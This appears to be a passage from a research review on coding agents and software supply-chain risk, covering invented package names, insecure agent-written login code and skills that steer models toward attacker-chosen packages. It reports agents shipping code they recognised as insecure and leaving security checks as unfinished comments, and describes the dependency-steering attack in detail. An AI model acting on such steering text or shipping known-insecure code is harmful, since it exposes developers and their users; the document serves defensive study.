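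An invented name in an import line does no harm by itself, because Python and Node.js don't download a package when a program imports it. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) explains that the same is true of Rust, whose build tool fetches a package only if the manifest lists it. The danger comes when the program stops with a missing-module error and somebody installs the package named in the error. Park ran into this when OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a web application that crashed, and Deep Research then recommended a `pip install` command for a package that PyPI didn't have. A coding agent with shell access can run such a command itself.

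### Rates in 2024

Spracklen and colleagues published the standard measurement, *We Have a Package for You!*, in 2025. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Of the packages that commercial models named, 5.2% did not exist. For open models, whose weights anyone can download, the figure was 21.7%. Together the models invented 205,474 different names. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article for the security vendor Aikido, gives a breakdown in which 38% of the names merged two real things, 13% resembled typing errors and 51% were pure fabrications. (The shares add up to 102%.)

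An attacker can exploit an invented name only if it comes up again, so Spracklen and colleagues also tested repeatability. They found that invented names often persist across repeated generations, according to *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026). However, Churilov notes that 81% of the names came from a single model each.

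### The same questions in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave five newer models the prompts from Spracklen and colleagues. About half of the 39,969 prompts came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model had written the rest. Each model answered each prompt once, without tools. Five answers went missing, leaving 199,840.

| Model | Share of package mentions invented | Python | JavaScript | Share of answers with an invented package |
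|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented mentions but the lowest share of answers that contain one. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't name a package. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so the figures may not hold at other reasoning settings.

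All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of what Spracklen and colleagues had found. They also invented packages more often for the model-written prompts (4.79% and 5.44% of mentions in the two sets) than for those from Stack Overflow (2.28% and 3.10%). Churilov suspects that model-written prompts differ more from the training data. Another possible reason is that these prompts call for more specialised libraries, since Spracklen and colleagues based them on descriptions of existing packages, as Zheng and colleagues mention.

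### How a correct import became an invention

These figures come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, published in November 2026. The first three versions gave a range of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 names that all five models invented. Churilov has replaced all of those numbers because his earlier method counted some correct code as wrong.

That method looked up each name in a list of packages that Spracklen and colleagues had saved for their own study, so any package published later looked invented. The larger error concerned Python imports. An import line contains the name of a module, which can differ from the name of the package it belongs to. For instance, a program that uses the package PyYAML contains the line `import yaml`. A check that looks for a package with the module's name can therefore flag a name as invented when the model made no mistake.

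For the fourth version, Churilov used a public table of about 1,157 import names to remove such cases. He kept any name that a model had also put in an install command, since `pip install` fetches whatever package has exactly that name. He then queried PyPI and npm, each in two independent ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart on 7 and 8 November. He counted a name as absent only if all the queries agreed. For packages that existed, he compared the publication date with the date of the model's answer, so a name that somebody registered after the answer still counted as an invention.

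The corrections lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed were correct imports. Djire and colleagues describe a related error in other studies, which treat modules built into Python as missing packages and so overstate the rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for this error in his own data and found no instances.

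He concludes that the 2026 models are level with the best commercial models of 2024, because all five fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the commercial average of 5.2%. The comparison probably favors the newer models. He extracted names using Spracklen and colleagues' method, so their figures may well also count some correct imports as invented names. Without his corrections, the 2026 models range from 4.61% to 6.08%, on both sides of the old commercial average. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may also have seen them in training. Commercial models have therefore improved little on this measure, if at all.

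The best open models have improved. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested, did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it has 671 billion parameters, and developers who run a model on their own hardware often use much smaller ones. Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and on average 29.7% of the packages these models recommended did not exist. The researchers asked for lists of packages in four languages, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Churilov's.

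### The names that all five models share

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in Churilov's data but account for 42% of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at once.

Churilov offers two explanations for the overlap. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name or by its module name, and every provider trains on much the same tutorials. Models also extend naming conventions too far. Four of the shared npm names begin with `@ember/`, a prefix that belongs to the makers of the Ember web framework. Programs import modules with such names, but Ember ships them inside its main package.

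Outsiders can't register names under `@ember/`, and the registries block some other names. The security company Socket reviewed the 18 npm names on Churilov's earlier list and judged that outsiders could register 12 of them. PyPI's security team said its rules allowed 41 of the Python names on that list to be registered, but didn't say which. More than half of the 104 names are one letter away from a real package. Durnas argues that npm's ban on names too similar to existing ones doesn't stop invented names, because they resemble nothing in the registry. That is less true of the names that models share.

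### Whether attackers register them

Churilov reported his list to PyPI and Socket on 29 April 2026. A day later he accidentally published it in his code repository, where it stayed public for six months. When he noticed, he used the mistake to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

Publishing the invented names had no detectable effect on whether outsiders registered them. In Churilov's main comparison, outsiders had registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. Across all his data they had registered 25 of 2,282 names, about 1%, and the share was the same for published and unpublished names. The statistics rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points in the main comparison, but Churilov calculated that the test could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. People downloaded the archived copy of the list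 only 20 times, so the result is weak evidence about a list that attackers actually read. Attackers can also make their own list, paying only for the model's answers.

One of the 25 registrations carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty packages, one of which was declared as a reservation of the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders register such names, as well as attackers.

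If 2% to 3% of answers contain an invented package name and somebody registers 1% of those names within six months, roughly two or three answers in 10,000 name a package that a stranger has since published. About one answer in 100,000 names the one registered package known to carry malware. These estimates assume that people register common and rare invented names equally often. An attacker would choose common ones, so the risk could rise quickly if more attackers took an interest.

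Attackers may have little reason to use invented names. The attacker who took over axios gained a package that many projects already used, whereas an invented name starts with no users. But it can still attract downloads. Durnas recounts that in early 2024 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed models recommending a Python package, `huggingface-cli`, that did not exist. He published an empty package under that name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

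Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names under which attackers had once published malware. This does not show that attackers chose the names because models suggested them. npm now holds 13 of the names with harmless placeholders, so nobody can publish malware under them again. PyPI has deleted the packages that used the other ten, but Churilov does not report whether those names can be registered again.

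The malicious npm package `unused-imports` has a name similar to that of a real package, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, which finds imports that a program doesn't need. Durnas reports that the malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in early February, and npm has since placed it under a security hold. She calls it only a potential case of slopsquatting because nobody can prove why the attacker chose the name.

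### A false name that spread by copying

Lanyado's experiment suggests that an invented package name is most dangerous once someone has written it where others will copy it. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found a name that had spread this way without any attacker's help, according to his colleague Durnas.

In January 2026 Eriksen registered `react-codeshift`, an unclaimed npm package name. A model had apparently invented it by merging the names of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools that rewrite old code automatically. The earliest trace of the name was a single commit that added 47 skills written by a language model. The name spread as people copied the project, and Eriksen found it in 237 repositories, including one where the text had been translated into Japanese.

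The skills included instructions to run the tool with `npx`, which downloads an npm package if necessary and runs it at once. After Eriksen claimed the name, the package received a couple of downloads a day, which Durnas attributes to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but download counts do not show who made a request, and mirrors and security scanners download packages too. Aikido also sells protection against such attacks. The copies in 237 repositories are better evidence of the danger than the downloads, because an agent following any of them would have run whatever an attacker had published under the name.

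### When the request contains the false name

An agent that reads such a skill has to notice that somebody else invented the package name, which models often fail to do. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 requests, most of which nobody could fulfil as written. Some were for impossible algorithms, and others named packages that the researchers had made up. The models caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time. But they wrote code 94% of the time when a request named a fictitious npm package, and 63% of the time when it named a fictitious Python module.

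DeepSeek V3.2 accepted all 22 fictitious npm and Rust packages it was offered. In one answer, it also gave an install command, a list of options and a security tip for the nonexistent package. The same model invented only 4.8% of the packages it named in Churilov's test, where the prompts contained no false names. A model's low rate of inventing names therefore does not predict how it will treat a false name from a skill, a tutorial or a developer's faulty memory.

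Dasu and colleagues also report that wording a task as routine work instead of a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points. They gave each request only one of ten phrasings, so the figure compares 23 requests that began "For our internal docs" with 62 different ones phrased as a casual or a learner's question. Because the tasks differed, the result conflicts less directly than it seems to with the finding from Amplifying's surveys that phrasing has limited influence on which tool an agent picks. The phrasings were assigned more or less at random, so wording likely has some effect, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 8 to 34 points, and the comparison is between the worst phrasing and the two best. The figure also covers every kind of hallucination in the test, including the impossible algorithms. Asking each model the same question in all ten phrasings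 would show how much the wording contributes.

A model can also recommend a package that exists but does something else. In the study, the model MiniMax-M2.7 recommended `pip install pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files, but the PyPI package with that name is an unrelated statistics tool from 2015. The installation succeeds, and a hook that checks whether the package exists would allow it. Churilov's rates also leave out such cases, because he counts a name as invented only if no package had it.

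### Agents that can look a name up

Unlike the models in these tests, a coding agent can search the web or query the registry before it names a package. If it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the command fails and the agent can choose another, but once an attacker registers that name, the install can succeed.

Park's 2025 test gives an early indication of how much the tools help. He first gave 11 models 100 Python web-development tasks to solve without tools. He then took the ten tasks that had produced the most invented names and ran them by hand in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many names as the models alone. Cursor, which he had connected to a documentation service and a web search, invented even fewer, but still made some up. Some of its mistakes came from the search, when it found a JavaScript package and wrongly inferred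 that Python had one too.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Park chose the ten tasks because the bare models had done badly on them, so a second attempt would probably have gone better even without tools. He also had a model write the tasks, with instructions to ask for the "latest" libraries. His chart of the task topics lists "WaveSocket" as a streaming library, and he later cites "wave" and "socket" as an example of words that agents spliced into a name. So at least some of the invented names may already have been in the tasks. The agents he tested are more than a year old, and Churilov left agents out of his 2026 study because search might remove the problem.

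### Defences while the model is writing

Researchers have also tried to stop invented names before they appear in an answer. The table compares five methods. For the first three, Djire and colleagues averaged results over eight small models, where the rate of invented names started at 29.7%. The remaining figures come from Liu and colleagues, who tested five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters.

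| Defence | Share of invented packages | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: add matching registry entries to the prompt | 18.1% | 1.10 to 1.70 times the generation time |
| Self-refinement: have the model review its own answer | 25.6% | 1.05 to 1.94 times the generation time |
| Greedy decoding: always take the likeliest next piece of text | 25.6% | No extra step, but less varied answers |
| Fine-tuning: retrain on answers without invented names | From 16.1% to 2.7% for DeepSeek-Coder, from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama | Score on a coding test fell from 72.6% to 45.7% and from 18.3% to 4.3% |
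| PackMonitor: block every name that isn't on a list | 0% after `pip install` | 1.07 to 1.28 times the generation time |

Retrieval lowered the average rate of invented package names, but seven of the eight models invented more npm packages with it than without. For one of them, the rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect that their npm index or the way they searched it caused the increase. In Rust, retrieval lowered the rate by 24.9 percentage points. However, Zheng and colleagues report that neither retrieval nor self-refinement effectively reduced invented Rust packages in their tests. They asked models for code, whereas Djire and colleagues measured retrieval only on requests for a list of packages. A model can more easily copy a name into a list than design a program around it.

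When Djire and colleagues told the models to install packages that didn't exist, retrieval and self-refinement were the best defences in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language. Even with these defences, most hallucination rates were above 40%. Greedy decoding hardly helped, unsurprisingly, because it only makes the model choose the most probable token at each step. It may even help an attacker, since a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt also repeats the same invented name.

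Fine-tuning costs too much if the retrained model can no longer program. PackMonitor avoids this by leaving the model unchanged. It watches the text as the model writes it and steps in only after an install command. Suppose the model has written the letters *w* of a package name and is about to add a piece *v*, to which it gives the probability *p(v)*. PackMonitor allows *v* only if some name on its list of 706,618 PyPI packages begins with *wv*. It then shares out the probability among the allowed pieces:

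p′(v) = p(v) / (sum of p over all allowed pieces) if *v* is allowed, and 0 otherwise

The model can end the name only when the letters so far form a complete entry on the list. This makes invented names impossible, not just unlikely, at least where PackMonitor is applied. Liu and colleagues have not extended it to manifests such as `requirements.txt` or tested it in a coding agent.

A package can be real and still be wrong for the task. If a model has begun to write `google-protobuf`, PackMonitor allows `google-`, because many real packages start that way, and then blocks the rest. By Liu and colleagues' description, the model can't go back and write `protobuf`, so it has to finish with some other package whose name begins with `google-`. They counted only invented names, so their count of zero doesn't rule out mistakes like the one with `pywfm`. All five models kept exactly the same scores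 on their coding test, but that test can't reveal such mistakes because it consists of small functions that need no packages.

PackMonitor also needs access to the model's internal probabilities. The company that runs a model can install it, but a developer who uses the model over the internet usually can't. If the list of allowed packages is copied from PyPI, a package that an attacker uploads there will be added at the next update. Liu and colleagues let users supply their own list, so a company that hosts its own model could use PackMonitor to enforce the kind of vetted list that Nesbitt proposes.

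## When the agent writes the code itself instead of importing it

A list of approved packages can't block anything if the agent doesn't import a package. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5.5 declared no dependency in 34 of its 180 runs without YUL. An agent that writes a feature itself also decides how the feature behaves in every situation the prompt left out, and no registry records those decisions.

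### Newer models write more of their own code

The July 2026 edition of Amplifying's survey suggests that agents now write code themselves more often. Claude Fable 5 was given the same prompts and projects as the older models in February. It made a clear choice in 761 of 810 responses and chose custom code in 163 of those (21.4%). The share was 11% for Sonnet 4.5, two model generations earlier, and 20.5% for Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in the same month as Fable's.

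The change is clearest for caching, which means storing the results of slow work for reuse. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable did in 16 of 28 answers. When asked to "add caching" to the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate server that many applications use as a cache. Fable wrote a small module that keeps results in memory and discards them after 30 seconds by default.

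Fable included a note with all 16 of its caches that named Redis as the eventual replacement. A reviewer can see from such a note what the agent rejected and when to reconsider the choice, for example once the app runs as several processes. But only 53 of the 163 custom answers named a replacement of any kind.

With roughly 700 answers per model, the doubling is unlikely to be due to chance. Amplifying attributes it to the newer generation of models, which may be right, but it collected the older models' answers in February and the newer ones' in June. It does not report whether Claude Code itself changed in between. As in February, Amplifying tested only new projects and had a commercial interest in the results.

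The trend is less regular for login. The custom share was 52% for Sonnet 4.5, 42% for Opus 4.6 and 64% (28 of 44) for Fable. Amplifying's list of winners by category shows only 20% for custom login in the same edition because it counts just the most common type, which uses the browser's local storage (9 of the 44 answers). In one of these answers, Fable explained that the hosted service Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create", so it wrote a login that runs entirely in the browser. Being able to finish the job alone is a poor reason to choose a login. Users can change any code that runs in their own browser, so this login is a placeholder and can't protect data on a server.

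### What the project gains and loses

When an agent writes the code itself instead of importing a package, the project has one fewer supplier. That code has no outside maintainer whose account an attacker could steal, no install script and no transitive dependencies.

Code that an agent writes itself also has no maintainers outside the team to search it for flaws and publish fixes. Dependency scanners can't check it, because they compare package names and versions with a database of known flaws, and this code has neither a name nor a version. Other scanners read the source code itself, but they look for known bad patterns and easily miss a safeguard that was left out. The four scanners that Ong and Vikati used found nothing wrong with login systems that accepted one-character passwords.

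"Custom" login code often imports packages anyway. In its February study, Amplifying counted every login on the Python project as custom, although it describes that code as "JWT + passlib". A JWT is a signed token that the server issues after a login and checks on later requests, and passlib is a password-hashing package. A project like this relies on an outside package for hashing and on the agent's own logic for the rest of the login, so both the package and the agent's code need to be checked.

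### What "add login" leaves open

The following login route for Flask, a Python web framework, is invented but typical:

```python
@app.post("/login")
def login():
    user = find_user(request.form["email"])
    if user is None:
        return "No account with this email address", 401
    if not check_password_hash(user["password_hash"],
                               request.form["password"]):
        return "Wrong password", 401
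    session["user_id"] = user["id"]
    return redirect("/dashboard")
```

The code accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones, so it passes the obvious tests. `check_password_hash` comes from Werkzeug, a package installed with Flask. The table compares the code with guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, as summarised in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026).

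| Left open | What this code does | What can go wrong | NIST guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password hashing | Uses Werkzeug's salted hash | Little, but with a plain SHA hash, someone who stole the database could test guesses very quickly | A salted hash that is deliberately slow to compute |
| Token lifetime | Keeps Flask's default of 31 days | A stolen session cookie can work for a month | A new login every 30 days, at the lowest of three security levels |
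| Revocation | Keeps no list of sessions on the server, so logging out only deletes the browser's cookie | A stolen copy still works after the user logs out | A logout that erases the session on both sides |
| Rate limits | Sets none | A program can try a long list of passwords | A limit of at most 100 failed attempts in a row |
| Account recovery | Offers none | Users lose access, or someone hastily adds a reset link that never expires | Recovery codes or a new identity check |
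| Error messages | Tells unknown addresses from wrong passwords | A stranger can find out who has an account | Not in the summary |

Importing bcrypt would settle only the first row. A complete authentication package can settle more rows, but the agent still has to configure it.

Singh and colleagues tested how often such gaps occur. They asked five assistants for a small Flask app with registration, login and a private page. The assistants were Google's Antigravity, Cursor, Codex with GPT-5.3, and GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with Sonnet 4.6. The researchers read the code and then attacked the running apps. The plainest of their four prompts asked for something "production-ready" but didn't mention security.

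With that prompt, none of the five apps locked an account after repeated failed logins or ended idle sessions. Three used Werkzeug to hash passwords and one used PBKDF2, but Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 used a SHA hash that the researchers marked as inadequate. All five apps prevented attackers from inserting commands into database queries. Four gave a generic error after a failed login, so the revealing messages in the example above are a less common fault. More detailed security instructions fixed many of these problems.

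The experiment is small, with apparently one app per assistant and prompt. The prompts also required Flask and hand-written database queries, and a framework with its own login system might have produced better results. But Ong and Vikati also found no limit on login attempts in any of their twelve sessions, which used different prompts and partly different models. It is therefore reasonable to expect an agent to leave out the limit when nobody has asked for one.

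### How often agent-written applications are vulnerable

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) is the largest study of real applications. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source projects in which AI agents, mostly Claude Code or Lovable, had made at least 90% of the commits and written at least 90% of the code. They then drew 200 at random from the web applications that were online. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each with two sets of auditing instructions, searched the code for flaws, and a flaw counted only if two of the researchers agreed it was exploitable.

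They confirmed 1,186 flaws, and 182 of the 200 applications (91%) had at least one. They rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical. Of the applications, 51.5% had a flaw in authentication and 64% had one in access control, the rules for which users can see or change what.

These rates don't show that agents write less secure applications than people, because the researchers audited no human-written ones. The median project took about eight days from first to last commit, and people working at that speed might do no better.

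Deng and colleagues attribute 658 of the flaws (55.5%) to security rules that the request never stated, such as checking input before using it or enforcing permissions on the server. This supports the view that leaving such rules out of a prompt is a security problem. However, the researchers inferred the reasons from code and commit histories because they generally did not have the original conversations.

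Another 50 flaws came from work the agent postponed and never finished. In one application, the login route looked up a user by email address and logged them in without checking a password. The agent left a comment to add the check once the database had a password field. The notes in Fable's caches are about growth rather than security, but nothing makes anyone act on them either.

Only 73 of the 1,186 flaws (6.2%) were classified as supply chain failures, and some of these were passwords or keys published with the code. For applications like these, a registry check would miss most of what the auditors found. But the study probably understates the risk from packages, because the researchers counted only flaws that an agent had introduced and that they could exploit in the deployed application. This method is unlikely to catch a malicious release that steals a developer's credentials during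 installation and disappears from the registry a few hours later.

The researchers also checked whether newer models repeat the same mistakes. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and requested the same feature again. With a short prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra reintroduced the flaw in 54 of 210 runs (25.7%). The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 83 runs and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol in 55, so a better model helped only up to a point. Across all the settings they tried, three identical runs gave mixed results in 22% of cases, so one run without the flaw is weak evidence that the next will avoid it.

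Benchmarks test the same ability under more controlled conditions. *BaxBench* (2025) combines 28 descriptions of web application backends with 14 frameworks to make 392 tasks. Each task includes functional tests and real attacks on the finished application. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which adds tasks of the same type, notes that all the leading models in the original evaluation had critical security shortcomings. Those models are now more than a year old.

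*How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), since updated with a newer model, compared AI models' fixes for real GitHub issues from SWE-bench with those by the projects' own developers. Llama 3.3 introduced 135 confirmed flaws and the developers 12. On a smaller set of issues, GPT-5.4 nano introduced 3 and the developers 2. The second result suggests the gap has narrowed, although five flaws are far too few to measure it. Fixing a bug also leaves an agent far fewer choices than building a login does.

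### How a flaw spreads inside a project

An agent that has written its own version of something may later write it again. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 series of five related tasks in established Python projects. They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each in two harnesses. Every task could build on functions already in the project, and later tasks could also build on functions the agent had written for earlier ones.

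The agents read 83.6% of the relevant project code in the first task but 35.4% in the fifth. They nearly always read their own earlier functions, yet the share they reused fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the series contained duplicated logic, while the share of tests passed hardly changed.

The measure of duplication is indirect. Ma and colleagues counted an existing function as rewritten if the new code didn't call it but did call at least 80% of the functions it calls. A model also wrote the reference solutions that defined what an agent should have reused, and a programmer might sometimes have good reason to make different choices. Even if some of the counted cases are false alarms, duplication matters for security, because a team that finds a flaw in one copy has to find and repair the others too.

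Agents also copy insecure patterns from nearby code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this with 96 server applications adapted from an extended version of BaxBench. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 had to add each application to a repository that already contained others. The existing applications were unrelated to the task, and the researchers varied only whether they were secure.

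Insecure neighbouring code reduced the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average, compared with no neighbouring code. The effect was much larger in a second test, where the agent filled in a function in real C and C++ projects that contained similar code elsewhere. The average gap between secure and insecure neighbours was 35.4%, but this test had only 20 pairs of tasks, all at places where a memory error had once occurred. Secure neighbours improved the results in the first test, so a team that repairs its first login route may also improve the code the agent writes next.

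When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code from the C and C++ test, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. They often knew enough to avoid the mistake but didn't apply that knowledge while writing. In Deng and colleagues' study, agents mentioned the risk without being asked in 90 of the 434 runs that reintroduced a flaw, but still delivered the insecure code.

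### No direct comparison with established packages

These experiments don't show whether the agent should have imported a package instead. There appears to be no published study in which agents built the same feature with and without an established package and researchers then attacked both versions. Twist and Zhang left for future work the question of whether agents reuse libraries sensibly or quietly rewrite the libraries' functionality.

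The nearest evidence comes from *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), in which Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues had agents rewrite 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. They also gave the agents details of other flaws from each library's past and told them to avoid those flaws. The new versions were more memory-safe, but when another agent searched them once for the old flaws, it found several per library on average.

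Bajaj and colleagues give no exact counts and don't report how many of the findings a person confirmed. This matters because most of the suspected flaws that agents reported in their work on Windows drivers were false alarms. They also didn't count the flaws that remain in the original libraries, so the result can't show which version is safer overall. It does suggest that an agent rewriting an old package may undo years of fixes for reported problems, even when it has the list. Mature login packages contain such fixes too, but nobody has tested whether agents lose them when rewriting those packages.

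It would be fairly easy to compare an imported login directly with a hand-written one. Researchers could run the same BaxBench attacks on both, because those attacks reach an application mostly through its public interface.

### Whether fewer dependencies mean less risk

One argument for fewer dependencies is that a flaw in one package can affect many others. Bajaj and colleagues recall Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in the Java logging package Log4j that affected about 17,000 other Java packages. Attackers could exploit a feature that looked up and replaced placeholders in log messages. Many of the affected applications probably never needed that feature, and an agent asked for simple logging would have had no reason to write it. Twenty lines of code that do one thing are also easier to review than a package and its transitive dependencies.

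The same episode also supports the opposite view, because the flaw had a name and a list of affected versions, so teams could search for it and install a fix. Even without a shared package, thousands of applications may well contain the same mistake in code that agents wrote for them, since models have strong habits and GPT-5.6 Terra reproduced known flaws in a quarter of its runs. No list would identify the affected applications. An attacker who learned such a habit could try to exploit the resulting flaw on many sites, and no advisory would warn their owners.

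Whether the agent should write its own version depends on what the code does. Amplifying considers this fine for a cache but "worth a second look for auth", and the evidence on login supports that distinction. A simple cache usually fails visibly, with outdated results or slow pages, as long as it never mixes up different users' data, while a login without a limit on attempts seems to work until someone attacks it. Hashing, tokens and sessions are also much the same in every application, so outside experts can maintain them for everyone. For these parts, a well-maintained package or the framework's own functions are the better default, even without a direct comparison.

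Access control is different because a package can enforce a rule about which customers may see which invoices, but only the team knows what that rule should be. Access control was the largest category in Deng and colleagues' audit, with 339 of the 1,186 flaws, and the agent would still have had to write most of these rules even if it had imported more packages.

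## How text written by outsiders can change the choice

A developer who types "add login" writes only a small part of the text an agent reads before it picks a package. The harness adds its own instructions and the project's instruction files. The agent may also load a skill for web apps, search npm, read a few package descriptions and open the documentation of a company that sells login services. The model receives all of this in a single context and doesn't reliably distinguish the developer's request from text on a page it has opened.

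Text written by people outside the team usually influences the choice legitimately, since documentation is supposed to tell readers what to install. But perhaps nobody on the team has read that text. A mistake in it can cause harm without any attacker, as when the false package name `react-codeshift` spread through copied skills.

### A skill that favours one package

*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can use a skill to make a model choose a particular package. The paper calls this attack dependency steering. The developer's request is harmless, and the attacker controls only the skill, which the developer might get from a marketplace, a project template or a public repository. A skill can do longer-lasting damage than a single bad web page because the agent loads it again for later tasks.

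The researchers tested five open models, none newer than early 2025. Each model received a skill together with ordinary Python requests from Spracklen and colleagues' prompts, limited to tasks related to `requests`, a popular package for calling web services. The package to be promoted was called `awesome_request`. The measure of success was the targeted hallucination rate:

THR(S) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ P(target ∈ Deps(M(S, q))), summed over all requests q in Q

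M(S, q) is the model's answer to request q with skill S loaded, and Deps is the set of all packages that appear in the answer's imports, install commands or dependency files. With one answer per request, the rate is the share of answers that include the target in this set.

| Model | Skill that openly recommends the package | Skill tuned by software to raise the rate | Tuned skill, Stack Overflow questions |
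|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 79% | 39% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 67% | 90% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 61% | 94% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 88% | 100% | 62% |

A language model wrote the prompts used for the first two columns of results. The open recommendation is the most instructive case for defenders because it involves no trickery. The three Qwen coding models usually followed it on the model-written prompts, but in only 10% to 28% of answers to Stack Overflow questions. Skills tuned on one model often worked on others, so switching models is not a dependable defence.

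The rates for tuned skills are upper limits because Liu and colleagues turned off the part of their scoring that rewarded skills for being inconspicuous. The table therefore doesn't show how well a skill would work if it also had to escape a careful reader's notice. Judging by the percentages, the test sets had only about 20 to 80 requests each. The researchers didn't test any commercial agents, and they measured only whether a model named the package, not whether anything installed it.

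The steering failed completely when the researchers removed the package's name from the skill or heavily obscured it. Someone reviewing a skill before installing it can therefore look for the packages it names and check who publishes each one, although a simple text search may not find them all.

Liu and colleagues also ran the five tuned skills, one per model, through eight scanner set-ups. Of the three that examine a skill without running it or using a language model, two found nothing and one gave a low-severity warning. Of the four that use a language model or agents, Snyk's flagged all five skills and the others flagged none. SandyClaw, a commercial product that runs a skill in a sandbox and monitors its behavior, also flagged all five. The study reports no results for harmless skills, so it's unclear how many false alarms Snyk's scanner and SandyClaw would raise.

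All eight set-ups examine the skill, whereas the vetted list that Nesbitt proposes would have blocked `awesome_request` itself.

### Dependencies written as sentences

Harmless skills also bring in packages, often without declaring them. A skill is mainly a file called SKILL.md, which has a few labelled fields, such as name and description, followed by instructions in plain language. The instructions might include "Resize the images with sharp, and install it if it is missing." The skill then depends on sharp, an npm package, but no manifest lists that dependency.

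In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,434,046 skills from GitHub, using a June 2026 snapshot of a public index. Only 1.4% had a field that could declare a dependency, but 36.6% directly depended on a package (15.5%), another skill (8.9%) or an external service (22.3%).

Companies keep track of their components with a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory that a tool usually generates from manifests, lockfiles and build data. These tools do not interpret sentences, and they have no category for a skill that relies on another skill. Jia and colleagues tested five widely used SBOM tools on 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. The best tool, from Microsoft, found 56% of the package dependencies, and 60% of what it reported was correct. The team's own analyser found 97%, and 89% of what it reported was correct. The comparison favours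 the analyser, which the team designed for this format and tested on its own benchmark, but the ordinary tools also do worse because they do not interpret the sentences in which a skill can name its packages.

A skill can also bring in packages that it doesn't name. If it includes an instruction to use a second skill, it inherits the second skill's packages, much like transitive dependencies. The skill `windows-95-web-designer` names no packages and only three other skills, but it reaches 1,754 packages through them. Across the whole collection, skills inherited about 72% of their npm packages this way.

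The same applies to packages that attackers have already compromised. Jia and colleagues found 3,413 skills that lead to axios, all but 68 only through another skill. On inspection, they found that the problem was install instructions without a version. An agent that followed one of them during the March attack could have installed the trojan. These counts don't measure what agents actually installed, because they include optional dependencies and an agent may never load the second skill or run its commands.

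*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines mistakes by well-meaning authors in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, a public registry. Most of the skills contain neither a `package.json` nor a `requirements.txt`. The researchers estimate that about 910 skills have a risky install instruction in SKILL.md, such as one to download a script and run it immediately, while only about 40 have one in an installer script. Scanning SKILL.md is also more important because the agent reads it whenever it uses the skill, whereas harnesses do not run installers automatically.

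Skills also pass on old choices of package version. Where Li and colleagues could determine the versions, 49.6% of skills depended on a release with a known flaw, and in most of those the flaw was public before the author published the skill. One author had copied a single list of versions into 40 skills, and that list accounted for 1,092 of the 1,350 cases in which a skill pinned a Python package to an exact version with a known flaw. Input from an agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills, which limits the danger.

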